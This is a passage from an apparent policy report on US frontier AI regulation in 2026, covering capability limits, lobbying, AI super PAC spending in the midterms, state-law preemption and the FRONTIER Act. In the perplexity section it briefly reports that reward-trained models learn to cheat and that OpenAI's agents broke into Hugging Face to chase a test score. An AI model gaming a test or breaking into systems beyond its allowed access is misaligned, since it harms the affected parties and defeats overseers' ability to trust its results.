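Also on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web reported that they wrote they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

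Such limits need a measure, and Pachocki suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model always gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8. A better model that always gives it one in four has a perplexity of 4. In general, perplexity is exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ), where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the *i*th of *N* words. Perplexity takes little computation to measure, and researchers already know how it changes with computing power.

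Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, criticised this choice on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could easily game it, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. This training can make a model far better at hacking without making it any better at predicting text, so a company close to its limit would have a strong reason to use more of it. This would be a bad incentive, because models trained for rewards sometimes learn to cheat for them, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in pursuit of a test score.

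Kaplan works for OpenAI's closest competitor, but outsiders can check most of these criticisms. He did not reject the idea of limits, and he published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate. A set of tests, some of them secret, would be harder to game than a single number, though developers would argue over how to weigh the results.

### Whether the companies want to capture their regulator

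The day after Amodei's September essay, David Sacks told him and Altman, in a post reproduced by Townhall (2026), to slow down if their unreleased models frightened them. He argued that they could do this themselves because OpenAI and Anthropic had a duopoly at the frontier. He said they did not need an antitrust exemption, a regulator to approve their products, or evaluators tied to Anthropic's investors to police companies that were not at the frontier. If they refused to act without their preferred laws, he wrote, the public would know they were seeking regulatory capture. Sacks comes from venture capital, an industry that invests in many of the companies such laws might one day cover.

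He is right that each company can slow down alone, and Anthropic has since done so for at least six weeks. But a company that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors. Amodei says that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China, according to Freedom Bunker. A company with a three-month lead would lose about half of it in six weeks, and all of it in a 90-day wait that no other company observed. Once it had fallen behind, its restraint would no longer slow progress at the frontier.

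Each of the two companies would lose less under an agreement, but antitrust law could be an obstacle. Sacks told them to stop asking for an exemption, and in the same post wrote that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was for them "to agree not to build it". American law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce. Felstead (2026) warned in June, in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, that this rule might prevent a coordinated pause. Even before the current dispute, *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) described antitrust concerns making companies hesitate over ordinary cooperation on safety. Congress could solve this with a narrow exemption for safety agreements, which would be easier to defend if officials approved and published each agreement.

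China is a problem for both sides, because neither an American law nor the voluntary slowdown that Sacks recommends would bind Chinese developers. Amodei wants tighter export controls on chips to preserve the American lead while developers take more care.

The companies have money at stake. Anthropic went public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) reports that the company spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Hot Air, a conservative site, argues that the evaluators Amodei wants belong to a network of organisations that Anthropic, its investors and its founders control. Shared donors and personal ties fall well short of control, but they are a fair reason to demand strict conflict-of-interest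 rules. If the government assigned evaluators and paid them from a levy on developers, that would weaken this objection and stop companies from choosing lenient evaluators.

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, argues that rules only rich companies can afford would let those companies keep out newcomers. The revenue and spending thresholds in Anthropic's framework would almost certainly exempt a company like his, though the framework would burden a start-up that had grown large enough to challenge the leaders. The proposed wait is even harder to explain as an attack on competitors, because it applies to models that advance the frontier and would give everyone else time to catch up.

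People who want stronger rules suspect a different kind of capture, in which regulation lets dangerous work continue. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, so officials who judge models one at a time would end up approving dangerous work (Common Dreams, 2026). Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a non-profit, thinks the rules Amodei proposes would still let progress accelerate dramatically. Casar responded to the essay by repeating that AI too powerful for humans to control should be illegal.

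The October draft gives this second suspicion more support than the first. Its provisions would have done little to keep competitors out, but they would have made it hard for any government to stop Anthropic. Bullock liked Amodei's November essay but did not believe Anthropic would act on it, because the only federal bill the company had promoted contained almost nothing from the essay. Amodei had written that advocating for the five principles would be one of his top priorities. To find out whether Anthropic would act, Bullock proposed that somebody write the strong bill the essay describes and ask the company to say publicly whether it supports the bill.

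## AI money in the 2026 US midterm elections

While Anthropic was showing its draft bill to congressional offices, two networks of political committees were trying to influence who would be elected to Congress. Leading the Future, which gets most of its money from AI investors and the president of OpenAI, wants a single set of light national rules. Public First, whose largest known donor is Anthropic, wants stricter rules. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI super PACs, including these two networks and some smaller groups, spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats.

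### A strategy from the crypto industry

Leading the Future copied its strategy from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC. Fairshake raises a lot of money, supports friendly candidates in both parties, and spends so much against one critic that other politicians hesitate to oppose the industry. In 2024, Fairshake and its affiliates spent $133 million on congressional races, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates*. About $40 million of that went to defeating Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee and distrusted crypto. Fairshake and Leading the Future share a strategist, Josh Vlasto, and two major donors, the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz.

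Brown's defeat removed only one senator in 100. The strategy works when many others change their positions to avoid being targeted too, which costs the super PAC nothing extra. Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation said early in 2026 that members of both parties feared the AI industry would repeat what Fairshake had done.

This kind of threat becomes less effective when it fails publicly. Fairshake spent $64 million in 2026 to keep Brown from returning to the Senate, but he won anyway (White 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*).

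### The two networks and their money

Fortune (2025) reported that Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with $100 million in backing. It received about half that amount that year. Its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) lists $25 million from Andreessen and Horowitz's firm, $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna, and $100,000 from a company linked to the AI search firm Perplexity. Andreessen and Horowitz gave another $25 million in February 2026, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in White's database of election filings.

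*Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) and Scripps News both report that Leading the Future raised $125 million. That figure probably counts $50 million twice, because the filings list the firm's gifts and then attribute the same money to its two founders. A total of about $75 million is also consistent with the group's payments and remaining cash. By Koltai's figures, it had paid out about $52 million shortly before the election, and Stan reports that it had just over $20 million left afterwards.

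Former congressmen Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, set up Public First in response. Its main organisation is a non-profit, Public First Action, which had raised $80 million by September, half of it from Anthropic. Anthropic stipulated that its money could not be used to influence federal elections. The donation can still pay for staff, polling and issue campaigns, which leaves more of the other donors' money for elections.

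| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation, with one national framework that overrides state laws | Stricter safeguards, and no override of state laws without adequate federal ones |
| Main organisation | A super PAC | A 501(c)(4), Public First Action |
| Super PAC for Democrats | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Super PAC for Republicans | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
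| Largest known donors | Andreessen and Horowitz, $50 million; the Brockmans, $25 million | Anthropic, $40 million, not for federal elections |
| Total raised | $80.8 million | $80 million by September |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |

The last row covers more than campaigning for House and Senate candidates. White's database shows that Leading the Future spent $37.3 million on such campaigning. If all AI super PACs together spent $79 million, the others spent about $42 million, so Public First's figure must include other spending, perhaps on issue advertising and running costs.

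The two networks' aims are closer than their advertising battles suggest. According to an article on the website of Rep. Lieu's office, both support some guardrails, especially for children, and they disagree most about whether a federal standard should override state laws. This disagreement matters a lot for catastrophic risk because almost all binding American rules on frontier AI developers are state laws.

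### Alex Bores and New York's 12th district

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, the lead sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, as its example. He was running for Congress in a Manhattan district where the winner of the June 2026 Democratic primary was almost certain to take the seat. According to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*, he wanted mandatory reporting and independent safety tests for frontier models, and government plans for an AI emergency that might include a kill switch. He also proposed taxing AI use and shares in frontier developers to compensate people who lost their jobs.

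The network's advertisements attacked Bores on other grounds, criticising his past job at Palantir, a software company that works for the immigration agency ICE, which many Democratic voters detest. He replied that he had left Palantir because of its work for ICE, and that Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale was helping to pay for the attacks.

| Source of money | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Against Bores | $8.2 million |
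| Public First | For Bores | More than $13 million |
| You Can Push Back, funded by a crypto executive | For Bores | $3.3 million |
| DREAM NYC, backed by AI workers and people from the AI safety movement | For Bores | $2.5 million |
| Employees of AI companies, giving directly to the campaign | For Bores | More than $450,000 |
| Michael Bloomberg, the city's former mayor | For Micah Lasher | At least $10 million |

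Public First's share was $15 million, according to a Bloomberg News report carried by NDTV Profit. Even using the lower figure, about $19 million supported Bores and about $18 million opposed him or supported his main rival, Micah Lasher. Lasher won 39% to 35% with most of the votes counted.

Nobody can tell how much the AI industry's money contributed to Bores's defeat, though the result looked like a victory for the industry. Lasher had the endorsements of the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, and of Governor Hochul, for whom he had worked. Bloomberg alone spent more on Lasher than Leading the Future spent against Bores. The attacks also brought Bores national attention, sympathetic coverage and much of the money on his side. He trailed by nine points in an April poll and by at most four in the May polls, some of which had him ahead. He gained ground as the spending grew, but the attacks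 may have limited his gains, or the publicity they created may have added to them.

Betting odds don't settle the matter either. Bores's odds on the prediction market Kalshi rose from 10% when Leading the Future entered the race in November 2025 to 31% on the day before the vote. Lasher's odds also rose, from 61% to 68%, presumably because other candidates faded. A shift of just over two points from Lasher to Bores would have changed the winner, so several factors may each have been enough to decide the race.

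The campaign did not work well as a warning to other politicians. In his victory speech, Lasher told the "two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either, Fortune (2026) reported. He had promised to support a national moratorium on data-centre construction, which Leading the Future's donors would strongly oppose. The network did not celebrate the result, which Nathan Calvin of Encode took as a sign that it knew it was not responsible, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). On the same day, Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who had defied White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill, won a state Senate race in which he campaigned against AI super PACs.

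Leading the Future did not spend against anyone else for the rest of the election. Still, a state legislator considering sponsoring a frontier AI law can see that the last person to do so drew $8 million of hostile advertising and lost. Whether that legislator also expects $19 million of help probably matters as much as who caused Bores's defeat.

### Ten of 17 and 41 of 48

In November, ten of the 17 congressional candidates Public First backed won, as did 41 of the 48 Leading the Future backed, according to the Bloomberg report. Two of Leading the Future's races had not yet been called.

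Leading the Future had a success rate of 85% and Public First had 59%, but the difference does not show that Leading the Future's money was more effective, because the network supported many candidates in safe seats. The table shows two invented networks whose money has no effect, and its percentages are each candidate's chance of winning without help.

| | Candidates in safe seats | Candidates in close races | Expected winners |
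|---|---|---|---|
| Network that prefers safe seats | 40, each with a 95% chance | 8, each with a 40% chance | 41.2 of 48 |
| Network that prefers close races | 5, each with a 95% chance | 12, each with a 45% chance | 10.2 of 17 |

Both networks could therefore have achieved their actual records without changing a single vote. Fairshake's results show this problem in practice. Its spokesman claimed a success rate of about 92%, but by White's count it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and only ten of the 18 competitive ones.

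Supporting safe candidates can still be rational. A sitting member who receives money may take the donor's calls, and Leading the Future can achieve part of its aim by helping to block new rules. Its spokesman pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. But the national framework his group wants also needs 60 votes, and friendly members in safe seats are more useful for blocking a law than for passing one.

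A safe seat may also have had a close primary. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that Leading the Future spent $27.38 million on primaries because it thought money could do more there to make candidates known and shape their views on AI. The November totals don't show whether this spending worked. In an early test, the Illinois primaries in March, AI and crypto groups lost many of the races they had spent money on (Fortune, 2026).

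The AI networks mostly stayed out of close general elections. Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to them by late October. The main exception was South Carolina, where Leading the Future's committees spent $4 million to $5 million, depending on the count, on Republican senator Darline Graham. Trump had carried the state by 18 points in 2024, but Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Two Republican House candidates whom the network backed with more than $500,000 each, Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, also lost.

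Public First helped to elect Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, by giving $3 million to a committee that supported him. It also spent $600,000 against the Republican whom Manny Rutinel unseated in Colorado (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*). Rutinel helped write Colorado's AI law, which began as a measure against discrimination by automated systems. Both men know from experience how companies bargain over a bill, and Wiener has worked specifically on catastrophic risk. However, the $15 million spent on Bores was almost a quarter of everything Public First says it spent, and several of the Republicans it supported lost.

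Voters turned against Trump's party across the country, which hurt Republicans backed by either network. Leading the Future had put about half of its candidate spending into supporting Republicans, so it would probably have done badly even if nobody had cared about AI. Carson's description of the results as "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts" is therefore too strong.

Some of the candidates the group helped also disagree with it. Byron Donalds, the Republican governor-elect of Florida, benefited from more than $2 million of its advertising and then publicly backed state AI rules that its funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries in the House, called for federal guardrails and said that AI could cure cancer but "could also destroy our kids".

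Donors had begun to have doubts before the election. After the Bores race, Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because OpenAI's employees objected strongly. This kept the money out of the election without any new law. Ron Conway, an investor and the network's only prominent Democratic donor, said through a spokesperson in October that he would not give again. Sam Altman said the same month that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The network still plans to campaign in 2028.

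### What voters think about AI, and what decides their votes

Polls before and during the election found that most Americans were uneasy about AI, however the question was worded:

- 70% were more worried than excited about AI, in a survey of more than 7,000 adults by NBC News (2026).
- 64% said that AI was developing "too fast", according to AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), which reports an October poll by the AP-NORC research centre.
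- 58% of adults were concerned that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, in a Pew Research Center survey cited by the Los Angeles Times in February.
- Two-thirds of voters said that AI would harm society more than help it, in NBC's exit poll in November.

None of these poll questions mentions catastrophe. People worried about electricity bills, children using chatbots or human extinction could all give the same answers, so the polls show support for doing something about AI but not what people want done.

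They also measure concern, not salience. NBC's exit poll covered 45 states and surveyed voters at polling places and by post, telephone and online, according to Adevărul's *Doi din trei americani dezaprobă activitatea lui Trump*. It asked them to choose the country's most important problem from six options. The economy received 39%, the state of democracy 33% and immigration 14%. AI was not on the list, so the poll cannot show how many people would have chosen it. Some of those who chose the economy may have been thinking of jobs lost to AI.

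In another exit poll, more than half of voters said AI data centres were a major factor in their vote, though not the most important issue, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*. Republicans' votes suggest that this concern rarely outweighed party loyalty. Most did not want a data centre in their area but still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates, even though opposition to data centres was helping Democrats elsewhere.

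Ballot measures avoid that conflict, because a voter can reject a data centre and still vote Republican on the same day. Stan reports that voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the issue in November. This is strong evidence that people will act on the issue when they don't have to give up something else they care about.

The Democratic candidates Brown, in Ohio, and Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship of Texas, both made data centres central to their campaigns, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden who now works for a progressive advocacy group, expects members of Congress to fear voters more than AI money from now on. If he is right, the Fairshake strategy will work less well on AI, though members could satisfy many of those voters with rules on data centres alone.

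Jon Ossoff, a Georgia senator and possible presidential candidate, raised the risk of extinction in his victory speech, saying that tech titans were building bunkers while warning that their AI might wipe out humanity. This is weak evidence that the subject won votes, but it shows that a successful politician no longer considered it too strange to mention.

### Advertisements that do not mention AI

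Voters heard much less about AI from the committees funded by AI money. Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns and found that the advertisements often did not mention AI. Leading the Future's Democratic arm praised McAdams because he "fought back against MAGA", Trump's movement, while its Republican arm called Chris Gober of Texas a "MAGA warrior". Public First's committees also promoted a Republican and a Democrat in Texas with opposite messages about Trump.

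The Gober advertisement came closest to discussing AI when it praised technology investment in Texas as a way to "defeat China", according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Craig Murphy, a Republican consultant in the state, defends the practice, saying the groups are trying to help a campaign instead of talking about their own issue all the time. Other interest groups do this too, and a committee that wants its candidate to win would be foolish to ignore what voters care about.

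But the practice makes it hard for voters to judge why somebody is paying to persuade them. An advertisement must name its sponsor, but a name like Think Big or Jobs and Democracy does not suggest AI. A voter would have to look up the committee, the organisation that funds it and then that organisation's own funders.

Campaigning on other issues also hurts Public First more than its opponent. A group that wants to stop new rules benefits if voters never think about AI, while a group that wants Congress to require safety tests needs voters to ask for them. A million-dollar campaign about Trump doesn't inform voters about AI. If Public First's candidate wins because of some other issue, colleagues have no reason to think that voters want stricter AI laws. Bores, by contrast, talked about AI constantly and lost, but he could reasonably say afterwards that the spending had drawn attention to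 the subject.

### Donors whom the public cannot identify

Public First Action's website lists accountability and transparency as its most important AI policy issue, but the group keeps most of its donors secret. By the spring of 2026 it had passed at least $5.5 million to its super PACs, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*. Anthropic's gift could not be used for this, so the money must have come from other donors. The public does not know who they are, because when a non-profit gives to a super PAC, the filing only has to name the non-profit.

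By the eve of the election, Public First Action had given the super PACs $24.3 million, according to Koltai's figures. Jobs and Democracy received $15.4 million, Defending Our Values $7.9 million and the Public First super PAC $1 million. Some individuals gave directly to the super PACs, so their names appear in the filings. Dario Amodei, for example, gave $1 million.

Leading the Future is more open about its income, since its filings name the people and companies that fund it. It also funds a 501(c)(4), Build American AI, and gave it $500,000 in October 2025. According to NOTUS, such a group can run advertisements that praise or criticise a candidate's record on AI and need only report its total income to the tax authorities once a year, as long as the advertisements avoid phrases like "vote for" or "defeat". Transformer considers this less serious than Public First's arrangement because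 Build American AI is not the network's main way of influencing elections.

The network has been less open about its spending. The Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) describes a complaint that the watchdog filed with the Federal Election Commission in May. The complaint accuses Think Big and American Mission of paying suppliers through shell companies to conceal where the money went. Sledge's investigation found that more than $30 million had gone through newly created Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

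Timing can also hide donors. Building the Future, a committee close to Leading the Future, began advertising in mid-October and spent $2.51 million supporting Graham. On 1 December, after South Carolina had elected its senator, Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) still showed no income for the committee because the figures ended on 30 September.

Supporters of Public First say they have to counter a richer opponent. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley, gave $500,000 to one of its super PACs under his own name. He told Transformer that he wanted to offset the industry's political spending and that the non-profit arrangement seemed "pretty standard". The argument about a richer opponent was strong when Leading the Future was promising $100 million and Meta was planning to spend $65 million on state races. It weakened as Public First's own fundraising caught up,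 and in the Bores race the safety groups outspent Leading the Future by more than two to one.

The need to match an opponent's money does not explain why the donors should be anonymous. Carson has partly explained this by saying that they include employees of OpenAI and Google. People who pay to elect politicians their boss is trying to defeat have a good reason to stay out of a public filing. That reason applies much less to a wealthy investor or a company hoping for rules that suit its products, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the $24.3 million came from such donors.

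The secrecy also makes it harder to answer the accusation of regulatory capture that Sacks and others make against Anthropic. Candidates backed by Public First cannot disprove it by pointing to independent donors, because no public list of them exists. The law does not require this secrecy, and Anthropic announced its own gifts. Public First could name everyone who gave more than, say, $100,000, with exceptions for employees who fear for their jobs.

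## Congress and the fight over state AI laws

The two AI spending networks disagree most about preemption, the use of federal law to override state law, which Congress had been debating for well over a year before the midterms. A single federal law could remove most of the country's binding rules on catastrophic AI risk, and the effect would depend on what replaced them. The first proposal, in 2025, included no replacement, while the main 2026 bill would set national rules that are stricter than the state rules in several ways.

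### The coalition behind the 99 to 1 vote

In May 2025 the House passed Trump's budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate removed the clause by 99 votes to 1.

The 99 senators who voted to remove the clause had different reasons. Democrats did not want to free AI companies from the only rules they faced. Many Republicans thought states should govern themselves, and 17 Republican governors had written to Congress to say so. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who led the effort to remove the clause, worried about children online and about her state's musicians, whose voices a Tennessee law protects from AI imitation. Forty state attorneys general from both parties also opposed the clause, as did unions and child-safety groups, but few of the clause's opponents were thinking about catastrophic risk.

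Senators were less opposed to preemption than the margin suggests. Days earlier, Blackburn had agreed with Ted Cruz, the clause's main advocate, on a five-year version with exceptions for laws protecting children and artists. After she withdrew from the deal, the clause was certain to lose, and even Cruz voted to remove it. A narrower override that spared the laws these groups cared about might have divided the groups.

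Republican leaders tried again that November, this time through the annual defence bill. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, called the idea "AI amnesty" in *ALERT* (2025). Senior Republicans including Josh Hawley opposed it, according to Fortune's *Top Republicans reject Trump proposal to ban state AI regulation* (2025), and negotiators left it out. In March 2026 the White House and its allies hoped to attach preemption to a package of child-safety bills, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*. All three attempts tied preemption, which could not pass alone, to a popular or urgent bill.

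### Trump's order against state laws

After Congress left a provision overriding state AI laws out of the defence bill, Trump signed executive order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It directed the attorney general to create a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws and to withhold some of the money in a $42.5 billion broadband programme from states that have them. Two other agencies were to look for ways to override state rules.

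Unlike a federal statute, a presidential order does not override state laws, so the task force has to persuade a judge that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal statute. Its most obvious argument is that state AI laws burden trade between states, but in 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument against California's rules for pork produced elsewhere. The threat to the broadband money is also open to challenge, because Congress set the terms of that programme and a president cannot freely add new ones.

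National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* reports that by May 2026 the task force existed, but the Commerce Department's list and the other agencies' work had stalled. On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal law implicitly overrides laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes EPIC's response that the commission has no such authority. No court had settled the question by late November.

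The order may have mattered more as a threat. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law in May, before any court ruled on suits from xAI and the Justice Department. Pressure from Washington was probably not the only cause, since Governor Jared Polis had expressed doubts about the original when he signed it in 2024. Utah is a clearer example, and one that bears more directly on catastrophic risk. Doug Fiefia, a Republican, had proposed a law there much like California's SB 53. His bill would have required safety plans, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. On 12 February the White House wrote to a leader of the state senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A House committee had approved the bill without dissent, but the letter helped defeat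 it in the state senate without any court ruling that it was unlawful.

### How a Democrat came to support preemption

On 20 March 2026 the White House published its own four-page, nonbinding framework for a federal law. It asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Jay Obernolte, a California Republican and computer engineer, had spent months looking for a Democrat to sign on to a bill overriding state laws before he persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. LawAI, a legal research institute, reports that she was moved by the announcement of how well Anthropic's Mythos could find security flaws.

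Their 269-page draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, appeared on 4 June. It would have stopped states from regulating how companies build AI models but let them keep regulating how people use AI. In return, the largest developers would have had to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months. Both the limits on states and the developers' new duties would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

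The House Democrats' AI commission opposed the draft within hours, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes. Safety advocates and labour groups criticised it too. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that technology companies would use the clause to challenge a wide range of state laws in court. IAPP's *A view from DC* pointed out that the draft relied on private audits and gave no federal agency the power to block a model.

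Obernolte and Trahan changed both features. They moved the safety provisions into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), and introduced it on 23 July with two more sponsors from each party. The new bill would override fewer state laws and let the government stop a model.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers. Each higher tier also has the duties of the tiers below it.

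| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Over the past three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; have a yearly audit; report on risks from internal use every three months |
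| Very large frontier developer | Over the past three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed verification organisation, which reports at least every six months |

A company must pass both financial tests to enter a higher tier, so one that had spent $5 billion on research but sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier. Officials may raise the computing threshold by regulation but may not lower it, so they could not extend the act to dangerous models that took less computation to train.

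The FRONTIER Act's rule on reporting incidents is much better than SB 53's. Developers would have to report any theft of a model's weights or any loss of control, even if nobody is hurt, so the rule would almost certainly have covered the Hugging Face break-in. But the bill sets no standard for isolating a model during tests. In August, Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic sponsor, asked for language on containment and for a committee vote in September (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). In mid-September the bill was still waiting for a hearing.

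The yearly audit checks whether a company followed its own framework, as audits under the Illinois law will. The verification organisations have the harder job of judging whether the framework and safeguards are good enough, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. If a verifier expected a model to bring $500 billion of benefits and thought a disaster would cost $10 trillion, the model would pass as long as the chance of disaster was below 5%. A developer that expects large benefits from its product could therefore justify a considerable danger, much of it to people who never use the product.

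The Commerce Department would license the verifiers and could revoke the licence of one that missed serious problems. Developers would still choose and hire their verifiers. The law would also shield a licensed verifier from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. That makes the work insurable, but it leaves losing the licence as the main penalty for carelessness.

The emergency power works as follows:

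1. The commerce secretary makes a preliminary decision that developing, releasing or internally using a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary can then suspend or restrict that activity at once, without warning if the danger leaves no time.
2. This first order lasts at most 45 days. The company can ask for a hearing, where the secretary has to justify the order.
3. A final order needs written findings. It lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only by making new findings.
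4. The company can challenge a final order before a federal court in Washington. It cannot challenge the first order there except on constitutional grounds.

The act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. Read literally, this requires the risk to exist now, but the disaster could come later. Anthropic's October draft would instead have required officials to convince a judge that the harm itself was imminent. The act would allow faster action, but a hostile president could have a critic's model suspended for weeks before a court considered the evidence. The act would also stop the government from using other powers against a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That limit might not cover an order like the one against Fable 5, which officials had justified by citing the danger of foreign military intelligence.

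Violating an emergency order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could face up to ten years in prison. Most other violations would cost up to $1 million a day. A company that failed to publish its framework for 90 days could owe $90 million, while SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation.

### What states would give up

In exchange, no state could impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. Companies and states might argue for years about the word "new", but the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as the targets. States could still enforce general laws, such as the public nuisance law used in California's suit against OpenAI. They could also still protect children, regulate people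 who use AI and set rules for their own purchases.

Unlike the June draft, the July text has no expiry date, so its override would last until Congress repealed it. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes Fiefia telling a panel on 1 December that "three years is a lifetime in AI". The July text also omits the June draft's whistleblower section. California's protections for employees would probably survive, since the override covers what developers disclose, not what their staff do, but most employees elsewhere would gain no protection.

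Timing is also a problem, because the act would override state laws as soon as it became law but give large developers a year to publish a federal framework. Officials would have 180 days to write licensing rules for verifiers, and the largest developers would then have a year from the first suitable licence to hire one. That duty could well start 18 months after the state laws had lapsed. Congress could easily fix this by keeping state laws in force until their replacements are ready.

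The override also does not mention, perhaps unintentionally, a plain ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, which legislators put in SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act. California might therefore still be able to pass such a ban, though developers would certainly argue that it conflicted with the federal scheme.

### Who wanted the bargain

Industry's main argument is that companies cannot comply with 50 different sets of state rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue, based on his assumption that companies would adopt AI faster.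 The estimate is a poor guide to the effects of the FRONTIER Act, which would displace only a handful of those state laws. Those few laws also seem to impose few conflicting demands, since OpenAI has already written one framework to satisfy all three states.

Supporters who care more about safety see a chance to trade limited state laws for federal power to stop a dangerous model anywhere in the country. The consumer group Public Knowledge came to support the bill after its sponsors narrowed the override of state laws, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Anyone who wants one national system also has a reason to act soon. "The longer you wait, the harder it gets," Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a think tank that favours light regulation, said of preemption in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026).

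In July, Americans for Responsible Innovation published *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). Unions lose less under the July text than they feared in 2025, because states could still limit how employers use AI to hire, monitor and dismiss workers. But the text gives unions nothing new, so they have little reason to help it pass.

States' more serious objection is that the trade relies on federal officials to enforce the new rules. The commerce secretary would appoint the under secretary who writes the regulations and licenses the verifiers, without a Senate vote. State attorneys general could also sue under the act, but if the Justice Department sued over the same violation, the state's case would stop until the federal one ended. An administration friendly to a developer could therefore hold up a state's case by filing a weak one and pursuing it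 slowly. With Trump calling the danger a hoax, a state that gave up its own law in 2026 would have taken a considerable risk.

### Trahan's November revision

After Democrats won the House, Trahan no longer needed to offer Republicans as much there. On 19 November she released a summary of a revised bill with what she calls "floor preemption", meaning it would override only state laws that protect the public less than the federal act does. Lau and colleagues add that the new version would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. By 1 December, Trahan had not published the full text and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. She may go ahead without him.

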